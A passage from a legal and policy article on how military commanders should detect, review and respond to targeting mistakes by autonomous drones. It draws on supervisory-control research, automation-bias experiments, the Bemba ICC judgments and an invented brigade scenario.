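That comes to just under 22 hours, so three people on eight-hour shifts could do it and have a little over two hours left for updating the charts and planting test mistakes. The plan should also name someone other than the operator who launched the drones to review the work. Each mistake needs an entry for its probable cause. Hathaway and Khan found that the American assessments had no standard way of recording causes, which made them hard to study together.

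No court has said how many records a commander must review, or what chance of finding a mistake is good enough, so the legal value of such a plan is debatable. Hathaway and Khan ask whether anyone has a legal duty to detect the errors of AI systems in war, but leave the question open. In the article's part on reform, to which Khan did not contribute, Hathaway argues that failing to take reasonable measures to identify and learn from repeated mistakes is itself reckless. But she directs that argument mainly at states, which must "ensure respect" for the law under the Geneva Conventions, and it does not follow that an individual commander is guilty of anything.

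The better argument for the commander's own duty is that the plan takes little work, since three people following it could have found the burnt tractors within a day or two. By the same reasoning, a commander who followed the plan would not breach the duty by missing a fault that only 2,600 more checks a day would have revealed. The 95 percent in the formula is a statistical convention, though, and a court would have no reason to treat it as a legal threshold. If drones were flying near a school, it would be indefensible to wait 15 days for a 95 percent chance of seeing the first mistake.

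An unopened alert is much like an unread report, so the commander should choose a setting that produces no more alerts than the staff can review. The commander should also write down the reason for that choice and what the search is likely to miss. A prosecutor could still use the note, but it would show that somebody had thought about the limits of the search.

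## How many systems people can supervise

The search plan is a way to find mistaken attacks after they happen, but only someone watching at the time can stop one. In the invented brigade's log, the operator had 14 seconds between the drone's classification of the tractor and the impact. The commander has to decide how many people to assign as operators and how many as reviewers, and how much to trust either group's reports that nothing is wrong.

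### The fan-out formula

Engineers call the number of robots that one person can manage "fan-out". Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot works acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time (IT) is, roughly, how long a person then needs to set it right. The formula is:

fan-out = NT / IT + 1

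If a drone can search for nine minutes before somebody should check on it, and each check takes one minute, the fan-out, or number of drones one operator can supervise, is 9 / 1 + 1, or ten. While the first drone searches alone, the operator checks the other nine and returns to the first when its next check is due.

This works only if the drones take turns. If each of the ten needs attention a tenth of the time, at random, then two or more will need it at once about 26 percent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add wait time (WT) to the formula:

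fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

If drones wait an average of two minutes for attention, the number this operator can supervise falls from ten to four. Some of that time is spent queueing for the operator, and some passes before the operator notices that a drone needs help. In a simulation by Cummings and Mitchell, each operator supervised four drones attacking air defences. Counting the waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators had not noticed problems. Even when the drones ran themselves and the operator dealt only with exceptions, the cut was 36 percent. The revised formula still gives only an upper limit. Ten drones would keep this operator busy all the time, and Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 percent of the time.

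Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in *Fan-Out Revisited* that the two most common models overestimate how many robots one person can manage. The study distinguishes how long a robot can actually work alone from how long its supervisor thinks it can. The larger the gap, the fewer robots the supervisor manages in practice. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* instead found that the largest workable team always equals or exceeds the fan-out estimate. But it simulated robots surveying an area, where waiting for help mostly loses time, whereas a drone whose supervisor is slow to stop it may kill a civilian.

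Fan-out calculations are based on the assumption that a robot needs attention when its performance drops. But a drone that has mistaken a tractor for an armoured vehicle and is diving on it is performing well by its own measures, so the operator sees nothing on the screen that would prompt a closer look.

If the brigade's 50 hours of flying a day are spread over eight hours of daylight, about six drones are in the air at a time, and two operators with up to four drones each could follow their searches. Attacks are harder to follow. If the 20 attacks come at random over the eight hours, two of them will start within 14 seconds of each other on about one day in six. If all 20 come in a single half-hour assault, the chance of such an overlap is about 96 percent. The commander should therefore limit how many drones may be hunting at once, as well as how many each operator has.

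### One commander and a hundred robots

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has produced the best evidence that one person can direct far more than ten machines. In November 2021 it held the last field exercise of its swarm programme in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* that one person can.

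The swarm consisted of small drones and ground vehicles, and its commander directed it through a virtual reality headset. The commander gave orders such as surveying a building. Software could choose which robots should go, and the robots planned their own routes. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm estimated workload every five seconds. Over 12 shifts, 377 of the 12,181 usable estimates, or 3.1 percent, were in the overload range. (The paper prints 3.2 percent, apparently because it divided by the normal readings instead of by all of them.)

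On 16 November one commander deployed 103 different vehicles in a shift, some of them simulated. During the first 35 minutes, while distinguished visitors watched, the shift involved 74 real vehicles. The commander was overloaded in 70 of the readings from those minutes, about a sixth of the time. The longest unbroken overload came a little later and lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, long enough for the invented drones to make 15 dives, one after another.

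Several features of the trials make the "Yes!" less useful to a brigade:

- There were only two commanders, and both had helped to develop the system.
- The headset ruled out eye tracking, so the figures for visual workload came from a model of a different task.
- Coded tags on walls and boxes stood for enemies and civilians, so nobody had to tell a farmer from a soldier.
- Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and passed instructions to the commander.

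The workload figures also measure how hard the commanders were working, not how many of the robots' mistakes they noticed. The commanders' remarks are more helpful on that point. Both said that picking out individual vehicles raised their workload, and one called it tedious and error-prone. But an operator has to do this to stop a single drone. When the network slowed, the positions on the display lagged by half a minute or more. "We were flying blind," one commander said. With a delay like that, the hypothetical drone would hit the tractor before the operator saw it start to dive.

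*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a more cautious way of staffing a swarm in the same DARPA programme, with the work divided among five roles. The commander follows events on the software but does not steer the swarm. An operator turns the plan into orders, and a "swarm health engineer" watches the network and the condition of individual robots. The other two roles are in the field. This arrangement suits the duty to inquire better, because a commander who is busy steering the swarm has little attention left for asking whether it is being steered well.

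The Pentagon is still developing software that lets one person direct a mixed fleet of unmanned vehicles. In November 2026 it announced progress and promised that the software would reduce operators' workload, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). A commander who receives this software will need to know what the operator can still notice when the whole fleet is flying.

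Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, consider it impractical to define one swarm size that people can manage, because the limit depends on the task, the display and the swarm's behaviour. They showed 34 people, recruited online, seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and they had to say what colour it had been. When the number of drones fell slightly, people tended to report that the work felt as heavy as before. When the number jumped by eight, their accuracy fell. These were civilians watching coloured shapes, so the result is only suggestive, but it gives the brigade a reason not to send up eight more drones in the middle of an operator's shift.

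### People who accept the machine's answer

Even an operator who looks at the right drone in time may accept a wrong label. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how readily people defer to a machine. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as tail shape. After five practice rounds, each person did ten more with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these rounds, the person then received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

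People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an algorithm, the predicted rate was 20 percent among those who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those who knew a little more, and 16 percent among those who knew most. These rates combine good advice with bad, and changing an answer is sensible when the advice is right, so they don't show that a one-hour briefing on AI would be worse for a brigade than none.

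For *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared their errors with those of 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. When the algorithm gave wrong advice in the easier rounds, the cadets had a predicted 8 percent chance of following it, while the civilians had an 18 percent chance. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 and 45 percent of the trials examined.

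This is encouraging for armies, though the cadets' training may not be the reason. They volunteered, and they had done much better when practicing the task, with 77 percent correct against 52. The experiment also measured only errors people made by acting on bad advice. For an autonomous weapon, the error that matters most is an operator watching a drone and failing to intervene, because the attack proceeds unless somebody stops it. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not test such omissions.

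They also cite a review finding that people make more of these errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. At a baseline error rate of 1 percent, an operator sees about 99 correct attacks for every mistaken one. Better software would make mistakes rarer, but it would also leave the operator less prepared for those that remain.

The Patriot attacks on friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003 show that this can happen to a crew watching a single system. Horowitz and Kahn report three deaths and blame a cascade of human and machine failures, including an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A commander had to find out which setting the crews were using and what they thought it did, because adding operators would not have changed that practice.

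Wrongly rejecting a system's output can be just as deadly as wrongly trusting it. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A commander who responds to automation bias by telling operators to distrust the software may only replace one kind of error with the other.

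### Brief checks in Gaza

The best-known report of a cursory human check concerns Lavender, which was target-recommendation software, not an autonomous weapon. In 2024, intelligence officers anonymously told the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* that each approval took about 20 seconds and that they often checked only that the target was a man. This would catch almost none of the software's errors, because a man mistaken for a militant would pass.

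The Israeli military, however, told *The Guardian* that April that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military could attack, and that its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of checks lasting seconds "likely incorrect". Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the controversy to the level of confidence that human commanders had chosen to accept.

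A directive to examine each target does not show how long anybody spent on it, and anonymous officers may describe one unit's habits and not another's. If the explanation by Kahn and colleagues is right, though, the problem lies further up the chain of command. An inquiry into only the analysts' diligence would miss that their superiors had set the confidence threshold for an attack too low. The invented brigade can avoid part of this dispute by having its software record how long each reviewer keeps each file open and who last changed the threshold.

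Scharf and Bazzy warn that insisting on human oversight where it doesn't work can distract from better remedies, such as technical safeguards. In the brigade's case, a drone that cannot enter the farming district is safer than one that relies on its operator to notice a tractor within 14 seconds.

### What the commander may leave to the staff

A brigade commander will not personally study 20 attacks a day, and the law does not seem to expect it. The judges in the High Command case accepted that a senior commander cannot follow every detail and may assume that responsible subordinates will carry out the tasks he gives them lawfully. The Tokyo tribunal's rule on prisoners limits that assumption, because it required those in charge to keep checking.

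The brigade commander can therefore leave it to the staff to read logs, match villagers' reports and maintain the charts. The commander should personally decide the operating limits, the number of drones per operator and whether to fly again after a warning sign. The commander also has to find out whether the reviewers are competent, because they can hardly be the ones to certify their own competence.

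A commander can check a daily report of 20 attacks if it comes with 20 pictures, the time spent reviewing each one and a note of the three cases that the reviewer doubted. Without these, a report that reads "20 attacks, 20 armoured vehicles destroyed" is only an assurance. Opening two of the records at random each day would take a few minutes. If the staff were wrongly passing one attack in 20, the commander would have about a 95 percent chance of opening the record of at least one such error within a month.

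Reliance becomes unreasonable when other information contradicts the report, or when the commander knows that the reviewers lack the time or skill for the work. The same is true when the reviewers are checking a machine's output. In a US Air Force experiment in 2025, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 planning problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. At 30 seconds per solution, one company's output would take more than 50 hours to check, so a commander who asks one officer to sign off on it by evening has not really delegated a review.

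A person's approval may also add little. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that in the next experiment, the best AI tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable and tactically valid. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans passed. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training does not typically cover such a scenario, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, it would make little sense to ask those planners to vet the tools' tactics. They would be more useful checking facts the tools may lack, such as when the harvest starts.

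Several reports can agree and still be wrong. Ray Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan in 2009. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls that radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos argues from this that people should keep the decision to kill in ground combat. The incident is at least as good an argument for checking where reports come from, because soldiers who have all heard that the enemy is near may all take the same movement for an enemy.

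If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of mistakes and work independently, only 4 percent get past both. If the second sees the first one's verdict and tends to go along with it, the figure will be closer to 20 percent. The second reviewer should therefore write down a verdict before seeing the first reviewer's.

### Testing the reviewers

The brigade already plants known mistakes in the records to measure how well its search works, and these can also show whether the commander can rely on individual reviewers. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. In the brigade, an officer outside the review team could add one false record a day to the 20 real ones, using an old picture of a tractor with a new time and place.

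A few precautions make the result more trustworthy:

- The planted records should look like the others and turn up at all hours, including the end of a shift.
- There should not be many of them. Reviewers who find a tractor in every fifth file will look harder than they would on an ordinary day.
- Some should be unusual but lawful attacks, to catch a reviewer who passes the test by flagging everything.
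- The officer must keep a list and remove the false records before anybody updates the charts or reports a burnt tractor to headquarters.

A month of these tests is too short to rank individual reviewers, but it would be enough to identify one who finds only half of the planted mistakes.

The brigade can also test for automation bias by borrowing from Horowitz and Kahn's design. Half of the planted pictures would carry the drone's label, "armoured vehicle, confidence 0.94", and half would carry no label. If reviewers recognise 27 of 30 tractors without the label but only 18 of 30 with it, the label is probably misleading them. A simple remedy is for the staff to hide the label until the reviewer has written down what the picture shows.

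The brigade should test operators in a simulator, or with unarmed drones over its own training ground, because a fake tractor on a live screen could make an operator call off a lawful attack or dismiss a real tractor as another exercise. The tests should include long stretches in which nothing goes wrong, since operators are most likely to stop looking then.

### During the attack or afterwards

Live supervision and later review catch different things:

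| | During the attack | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Time for each attack | 14 seconds | 30 minutes |
| What a person can prevent | This attack | Later ones |
| What it depends on | A working link | A record, or a view of the site |
| Likely human error | Doing nothing while a wrong label passes | Accepting "target destroyed" |
| Chance of seeing a pattern | Small, since each operator sees a few attacks | Good, if somebody compares districts and software versions |

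Live supervision mainly serves the duty to prevent harm, including the duty to cancel attacks under Article 57. It may be indispensable near a town. But the commander learns little from it unless the operator records what happened, and an operator who let a drone hit a tractor may not have noticed or may not want to report it.

The purpose of the duty to inquire is to learn how the force behaves, so it depends most on a review after the attacks by somebody other than the operator. A commander cannot meet the duty by showing that a person was watching every drone. The review must also come soon enough to affect the next flights, which is why the brigade has a limit of five attacks in an area. Operators can help by recording each attack they called off, because a tractor saved by an alert operator is evidence of the same fault as one that burnt.

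The brigade now needs two operators on duty and three reviewers. If illness leaves it with three people in all, the commander should launch fewer drones so that the remaining staff can still review every attack. Keeping both operators at their screens is tempting because the drones can go on flying, but unreviewed records would pile up.

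## Acting on a warning sign

Spadaro argues that an autonomous weapon's first malfunction, even if it is not a war crime, puts the operator and the commander on notice that it could happen again. If an operator later commits a war crime with the faulty weapon, the commander is responsible for not preventing it if they knew or should have known it was coming. To avoid that, the commander may have to take the weapon out of use until it has been reprogrammed or adjusted.

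The notice changes the commander's position more than the operator's. One burnt tractor is reason enough for the invented brigade's commander to inquire. But it does not make the operator virtually certain that the next flight will burn another, so the second burning may be no more of a war crime than the first. The notice matters immediately for constant care and military discipline, which don't depend on a crime. Acting on it also means telling the operators, who cannot watch for a fault they don't know about.

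### When it is the same fault

A warning about one version of a weapon should carry over to the next until tests show that the fault is gone. Suppose one of the invented drones burns a tractor on Monday. On Tuesday the manufacturer installs version 4.3, with a note that it "improves vehicle recognition", and on Wednesday a drone burns another tractor. The commander would have a poor argument that version 4.3 was a new weapon with a clean record unless somebody had tested that version on tractors first, because the note gave no reason to think this fault had been fixed.

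Those tests take some work. If version 4.2 mislabelled one in ten tractors with a raised loading arm, version 4.3 would have to make 29 passes over such tractors without a mistake before the staff could be 95 percent confident that it does better.

A change of setting is harder to judge. Describing the fault by what seems to confuse the software helps. "Takes vehicles with a long raised arm for armoured vehicles" covers a tractor, a combine harvester with its unloading pipe out and a crane lorry in a town. "Hits tractors near the mill" would miss the last two. "Makes recognition mistakes" is too broad to be useful, because it includes every error that the tests predicted and the brigade could never fly again if each one counted. Nobody will know the cause in the first days, so the commander has to guess, and a broad guess is safer because the staff can narrow it as they learn more. A drone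 that hits a barn because jamming has shifted its position has a different fault, and the burnt tractor gave little warning of it.

No court has ruled on how long a commander remains on notice of a malfunction after the weapon's software changes. The tribunals required information that pointed to the particular kind of crime, so a court would probably ask how closely the earlier malfunction resembled the later one.

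### Necessary and reasonable measures

Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander who has the required knowledge must take "all necessary and reasonable measures" within his or her power. The ICC's 2016 trial judgment against Jean-Pierre Bemba defines necessary measures as those appropriate for fulfilling the duty, and reasonable measures as those reasonably within the commander's material power. Material power depends on what the commander can actually do, regardless of the regulations.

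The judges distinguished three duties: to prevent crimes, to repress them and to submit the matter to the authorities who can prosecute. Failing in any one can lead to liability, and punishing the culprits later does not make up for a failure to prevent. From earlier cases, some as old as the Nuremberg and Tokyo trials, the judges collected examples of preventive measures:

- training the forces in IHL;
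- obtaining reports that operations were lawful;
- issuing orders aimed at the specific crimes, as opposed to routine orders;
- protesting against criminal conduct, or insisting that a superior authority act at once;
- postponing operations;
- suspending, excluding or redeploying violent subordinates;
- running operations in a way that lowers the risk of particular crimes.

Most of this applies easily to drones. An order not to fly over fields where the harvest has started addresses the specific problem, while a reminder to obey IHL is a routine order. Grounding a drone resembles suspending a violent soldier, but it can be required even if the drone isn't treated as a subordinate, because it is also a way to postpone operations or lower the risk.

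When a crime may have happened, the commander must at least investigate the facts. Commanders with disciplinary power must use it. Those without it may be able to satisfy the duty by proposing a punishment to a superior, or by sending the case to the judicial authorities with whatever evidence they could find. Commanders whose powers are too limited to deal with the crime must also hand the case over.

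### The Bemba case

Bemba's trial judges convicted him of murder, rape and pillaging that his troops had committed in the Central African Republic between October 2002 and March 2003. They sentenced him to 18 years, according to the ICC's *Non-Authoritative Summary of Appeal Judgment* (2018). He had responded to the reports of crimes. He set up an inquiry in the first days of the operation, and a court martial tried seven soldiers. He also addressed his troops, wrote to the UN's representative in the country and to a human rights organisation, and sent two further missions to investigate allegations.

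The trial judges found all of this "limited in mandate, execution, and/or results". The first inquiry questioned nobody about murder, did not pursue reports of rape and did not examine the responsibility of commanders. The seven soldiers stood trial only for pillaging minor items and small sums of money. One mission looked only at pillaging in a single town and apparently interviewed no soldiers. On another, armed soldiers moved among the people giving interviews. The judges listed other measures Bemba could have taken, including proper training, full investigations, clearer orders, removing offenders and keeping troops away from civilians. He could also have withdrawn his forces earlier, since he first considered doing so in November 2002 but did not do it until March 2003.

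In June 2018 the appeals judges acquitted him by three votes to two. The ICC's 2018 appeal judgment accepts that a commander must act in good faith, but rejects much of the trial judges' reasoning:

- **Hindsight.** Commanders need not take every conceivable measure. They may weigh costs and benefits, including the effect on military operations, and choose the least disruptive measure that they can reasonably expect to work. A court must identify the specific steps that a diligent commander would have taken at the time.
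- **Distance.** The trial judges paid too little attention to Bemba's difficulties as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country, where his investigators relied on local authorities.
- **Flawed inquiries.** The failings of an inquiry do not automatically count against the commander who set it up. They must be serious, the commander must know about them, and correcting them must be both possible and within the commander's authority.
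- **Scale.** The trial judges never estimated how many crimes there were. After the appeals judges had excluded acts outside the charges, one murder, the rape of 20 people and five acts of pillaging remained. Measures too weak to stop 500 crimes might have been enough for 20.
- **Motive.** Wanting to protect the troops' reputation does not make a measure inadequate.

The majority also held that prosecutors should have told Bemba beforehand that they would fault him for not redeploying his troops.

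Judges Monageng and Hofmański, in their *Dissenting Opinion*, would have upheld the conviction. They call Bemba's claim about the difficulty of investigating abroad speculative, because he pointed to no investigation he had tried and found impossible. A witness the majority relied on said that the first inquiry included local officials who knew the language and the addresses, and the dissenters take this as showing that the difficulties could be overcome. They think it irrelevant who was at fault for the flaws in an inquiry. In their view, a commander fails in his duty if a measure produces poor results and he doesn't follow up with others that are available. They also read the evidence as showing between 500 and 815 reported victims of rape and murder.

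The dissenters are more persuasive on the facts. The majority faulted the trial judges for not estimating the number of crimes, then acquitted Bemba without estimating it either. An expert writing for the ICC Forum's *Invited Experts on Responsibility Question* thinks the majority set the bar for commanders "quite low", and Amnesty International's *Making sense of command responsibility* finds that the judgment does not adequately address the issues raised by its point about remoteness. But the majority's warning about hindsight is sound, and the dissenters do not really dispute it. The dissenters also point out that the court's appeals judges need not follow their own earlier rulings, though they have said they will depart from them only for "convincing reasons". A drone commander should therefore not assume that the more lenient reading will survive.

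### A commander far from the weapon

If a drone burned a tractor behind enemy lines, the brigade could not send anybody to interview the farmer. The majority's reasoning would help the commander, since a court should not demand a site visit that nobody could have made. Even the dissenters might agree if the commander had tried to find out what happened in other ways, such as through photographs from another drone, a telephone call to the village or a request to an aid organisation.

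Distance is a much weaker excuse for continuing to launch than for failing to investigate. Bemba's distance from his troops made it harder to investigate, but he could still order them home, as he eventually did. The brigade's drones are on the commander's side of the front until an operator launches them, so the commander can ground them without access to the site or a foreign government's help. If the staff cannot find out what happened, that is a reason to fly less. A commander has a stronger excuse when the weapon is already out of reach, such as a cyber weapon in a closed network, or when a higher headquarters controls the launches.

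The majority's test for flawed inquiries also suits a brigade that relies on others for technical work. Suppose the manufacturer investigates and reports that the software "performed as designed". If the commander knows that nobody looked at the tractor pictures, and is able to ask again, even the majority would hold that omission against the commander. If the company refuses to share its data, the commander may have no authority to compel it. The dissenters would then ask what else the brigade could have done, and one obvious answer is that it could have closed the farming district to drones.

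### Who can do what

The table sets out the steps after a warning and assumes that the invented brigade controls its own launches.

| Step | Who has the power | What the brigade needs from the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the log | Brigade commander | Copies of data on the company's servers |
| Establish the facts | Brigade commander, with help from headquarters | Tools to read the log, and any explanation of the label |
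| Decide whether to continue | Brigade commander | Nothing |
| Narrow the operating limits | Brigade commander | New settings, if the company has locked them |
| Suspend | Brigade commander for these drones, headquarters for the whole fleet | Nothing |
| Correct and retest | The manufacturer corrects; the army's testers approve | The correction itself and a list of what it changed |
| Tell other units | Headquarters, though the brigade can warn its neighbours | Names of other customers with the same software |
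| Report upward | Brigade commander | Nothing |
| Refer people who misused the weapon | Brigade commander, to military police or prosecutors | Records of what its employees did, if they were involved |

The commander can make the most urgent decisions without the company, so waiting for its engineers is no reason to keep flying. The commander can do almost nothing to correct the software, though. The brigade can test a new version on unarmed drones, but it cannot retrain it, and it should not go back to an older version that nobody has tested for the current conditions.

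If every drone updates to version 4.3 overnight, nobody in the brigade can run the tractor picture through the faulty version 4.2 again. The commander should set aside two drones with the old version, block their updates, copy the log, and send headquarters a digest of it.

The brigade should warn other units before anybody is sure of the cause. "Version 4.2 may take tractors for armoured vehicles; check your recent strikes" is enough for a first message. A false alarm would take the other brigades an hour or so of looking at pictures, but if the warning is correct and the brigade waits a week for proof, each of them may destroy tractors in the meantime.

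People's conduct still has to be examined even if the software is corrected. If the operator sent a drone outside its area, or saw the tractor and let the attack go ahead, the commander has to discipline him or refer the case. An inquiry must also be able to examine the commander, who may have approved the flights over farmland. Bemba's first inquiry left out the commanders, and a brigade inquiry that examined only the software and the operator would repeat that mistake. Somebody from outside the brigade should lead the examination of the commander.

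### What suspension costs

Suppose that five of the brigade's 20 daily attacks take place in the eastern of its two marked areas. An early harvest has brought out tractors there, and one in five attacks in that area now hits a tractor. Over three days the drones would make 15 attacks there, three of them mistaken. Stopping those attacks would let about 12 armoured vehicles escape, or four for each mistaken attack avoided. In the western area, where the error rate is still 1 percent, stopping attacks would let about 99 armoured vehicles escape for each mistaken attack avoided.

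On these invented figures, the commander should close the eastern area and keep flying in the western one. The appeal judgment allows this because closing one area is less disruptive and should still prevent the harm. But the 1 percent figure comes from the tests, and the burnt tractor is evidence that the tests missed something. Before relying on that figure, the staff should look at pictures of the last 60 western attacks, which takes one person an hour. A complete pause for that hour would mean two or three fewer attacks.

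The brigade may also attack the eastern vehicles with another weapon. If artillery takes over the 15 attacks, one in ten harms civilians, and each of those hurts three people on average, between four and five people would be hurt, compared with three if each mistaken drone attack hurts one driver. Suspending the drones would then have made things worse for civilians. That doesn't justify continuing the drone attacks, since a planner who knows that one in five hits a tractor can hardly claim to have done everything feasible to verify the targets. The commander should look for a third option, such as using drones that strike only after a person has approved the picture, or leaving the vehicles alone unless they threaten the brigade's soldiers. Leaving them alone is also risky, because they may later shell a village or break through the line. When suspending the drones, the commander should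 decide what will replace them rather than leave the attacks to whichever battery is free.

### The first 72 hours

At nine on a Thursday morning, a village doctor calls the invented brigade to report that a drone hit a tractor near the mill at about five the previous afternoon and wounded the driver. She sends a photograph. The staff find the record of a flight that attacked an "armoured vehicle" 400 metres from the mill at 16:52, which the reviewers have not yet reached. In the three seconds before the attack, the label switched five times between "unarmoured vehicle" and "armoured vehicle", until the confidence score reached 0.91, just above the limit of 0.90.

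The deadlines below are illustrative, and no law sets them. Each is the latest time for a decision, counted from the doctor's call. If the count started only when somebody matched the report to a log, a staff that was slow to look would have more time to decide.

| Due | Decisions | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Stop launches in both areas and recall drones in the air; copy the log and block updates; warn operators, headquarters and neighbouring units | The duty officer, who then tells the commander |
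| 24 hours | Reopen the western area or keep it closed; set new limits; choose what replaces the drones in the east; send a full report to headquarters | Brigade commander |
| 72 hours | Keep the eastern area closed or reopen it with tested changes; refer anybody who may have misused the weapon | Brigade commander, with headquarters and the army's testers |

The duty officer needs the authority to stop launches without finding the commander first. One report and one odd log that match on the place, the time and the kind of object do not prove that the software is faulty, but they justify a short pause, which is easy to reverse.

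On the first day, the staff photograph the site, question the operator and search older records for labels that switched in the same way. If the search finds six such attacks and the pictures show tractors in four, the fault extends beyond the mill. If it finds none in the western area, the commander can reopen that area the same afternoon. If the doctor's photograph turns out to be a year old, the eastern area could reopen sooner, but someone would still have to explain why the label switched.

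If the manufacturer has not replied by Sunday morning, the commander should not reopen the eastern area just because three days have passed. Raising the confidence limit to 0.95 may not solve the problem, because the software may be just as confident about the next tractor, so the staff would have to test the change first. Somebody should also call the doctor back. She may be the brigade's only source near the mill, and she has little reason to report the next burnt tractor if nobody answered her about this one.

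## Judging whether a commander inquired enough

An investigator usually starts from a death and works backwards, and so knows which record mattered. The commander had to decide what to look at without knowing that. It is fairer to take the questions in the order in which the commander faced them:

1. What could the commander have found out? The answer includes logs, photographs, villagers' calls and press reports, whether or not anybody read them.
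2. What would finding out have cost in staff hours, in danger to whoever inspected the site, or in radio signals that the enemy could detect?
3. What did people know about the fault at the time? A test report or another brigade may have described it already.
4. Which measures were within the commander's reach?
5. Would a proper inquiry have prevented the harm?

The second question will settle many cases. In the invented brigade, looking at one picture of each of the day's 20 attacks takes about 20 minutes, while reading all 10,000 classifications takes 83 hours. A commander would have almost no excuse for skipping the pictures but would need little excuse for skipping the full reading. For checks between these two, the third question matters more. A search that would be excessive for a weapon with a long clean record may be reasonable in the first week after a software update.

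### Searching a log backwards

Suppose that a drone kills a farmer in a field on the ninth day after an update, and the brigade has stored 80,000 classifications from the first eight days. The investigator searches them by the field's coordinates and finds within a minute that, on day 6, the label on a tractor there switched back and forth between "unarmoured vehicle" and "armoured vehicle". Nobody had a reason to search that field on day 6, although the changing label looks like an obvious warning after the farmer's death.

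The investigator can measure how good a warning the entry was by checking how many similar entries were harmless. If one classification in 1,000 flickers in this way, the eight days contain about 80 such entries. If the other 79 were harmless, an officer who noticed this one would have had little reason to ground the drones. If 30 of the 80 were tractors that ended up labelled "armoured vehicle", the pattern was a strong warning, and a sensible search would probably have found it.

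A blind test is better still. The investigator gives the records, as they stood on the evening of day 8, to five officers from another brigade and does not tell them that anyone died. If four of the five find the fault in the time the brigade's own reviewers had, the reviewers should probably have found it too. The test is still slightly unfair to the commander, because officers who receive records from an investigator will guess that something is wrong.

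Logs are also evidence about the people who were supposed to read them. A server normally records who opened a file and when, so its access records can show that an alert reached the commander and stayed unopened. These records don't prove what the commander knew, because someone may have told the commander about an unopened alert, and a commander may open a file without understanding it. But a commander who did inquire has good reason to keep them, since they may be the best proof of the inquiry. Investigators should copy them early, before the people under investigation can alter or delete them.

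### Whether an inquiry would have prevented the harm

Article 28 of the Rome Statute covers only crimes committed "as a result of" the commander's failure to exercise proper control. The judges who confirmed the charges against Bemba in 2009 applied this requirement only to the duty to prevent crimes, because a failure to punish a crime cannot have caused it. They required prosecutors to show that the failure had increased the risk of the crimes, but not that the crimes would otherwise not have happened.

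Fellmeth and Crawford read the article more strictly, as not covering a negligent commander who could not have prevented the crime even by trying. They contrast this with the tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda, which did not require causation. The Čelebići trial judges thought a causal link might be "inherent" in command responsibility, but admitted they found no support for this in customary law.

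The two readings of Article 28 can lead to different verdicts. Suppose the brigade should have reviewed a random quarter of its attacks, but the commander reviewed none. A faulty drone burns a tractor on Monday, and on Tuesday an operator who has noticed the fault exploits it to kill a farmer. The review would have had a 25 percent chance of including the tractor, so skipping it raised the chance that the commander would miss the fault from 75 to 100 percent. That may be enough if a court requires only increased risk. The prosecution would fail on the stricter reading, because the review would probably have missed the tractor and the farmer would have died anyway.

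After finding the fault, the commander must also do something that works. Grounding the drones would almost certainly have stopped the operator, while a reminder to be careful might not have. A commander with a record of ignoring warnings could argue that reading this warning would have made no difference. A court should reject that argument, because the comparison is with a commander who does the job properly.

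Causation is harder to prove for the mistakes themselves. If an update raises the error rate from 1 to 5 percent, about four in five of the later mistakes are due to the update, but nobody can tell from the rate alone which ones. Engineers may be able to find out by running the picture from each attack through a saved copy of the old software. If the old version recognises the tractor, the update probably caused that attack.

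### The incentive not to know

Under the notice test, a commander has three choices. Keeping logs and reviewing every attack is legally safe but takes about ten staff hours a day. Keeping no logs takes no staff time and is also fairly safe, provided that the commander receives no other warning. Keeping logs but not reading them is the legally dangerous choice. A commander who doubts that the staff can keep up with the logs therefore has a reason to prefer a drone that records less, even though the farmers bear the risk of that choice.

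An active duty to find out, as in the should-have-known test, is the most direct remedy, because a lack of logs would no longer protect a commander from liability. But commanders can't tell in advance how much of the logs a court will expect them to read. The test also requires only negligence, which is a low level of fault for a conviction connected with murder.

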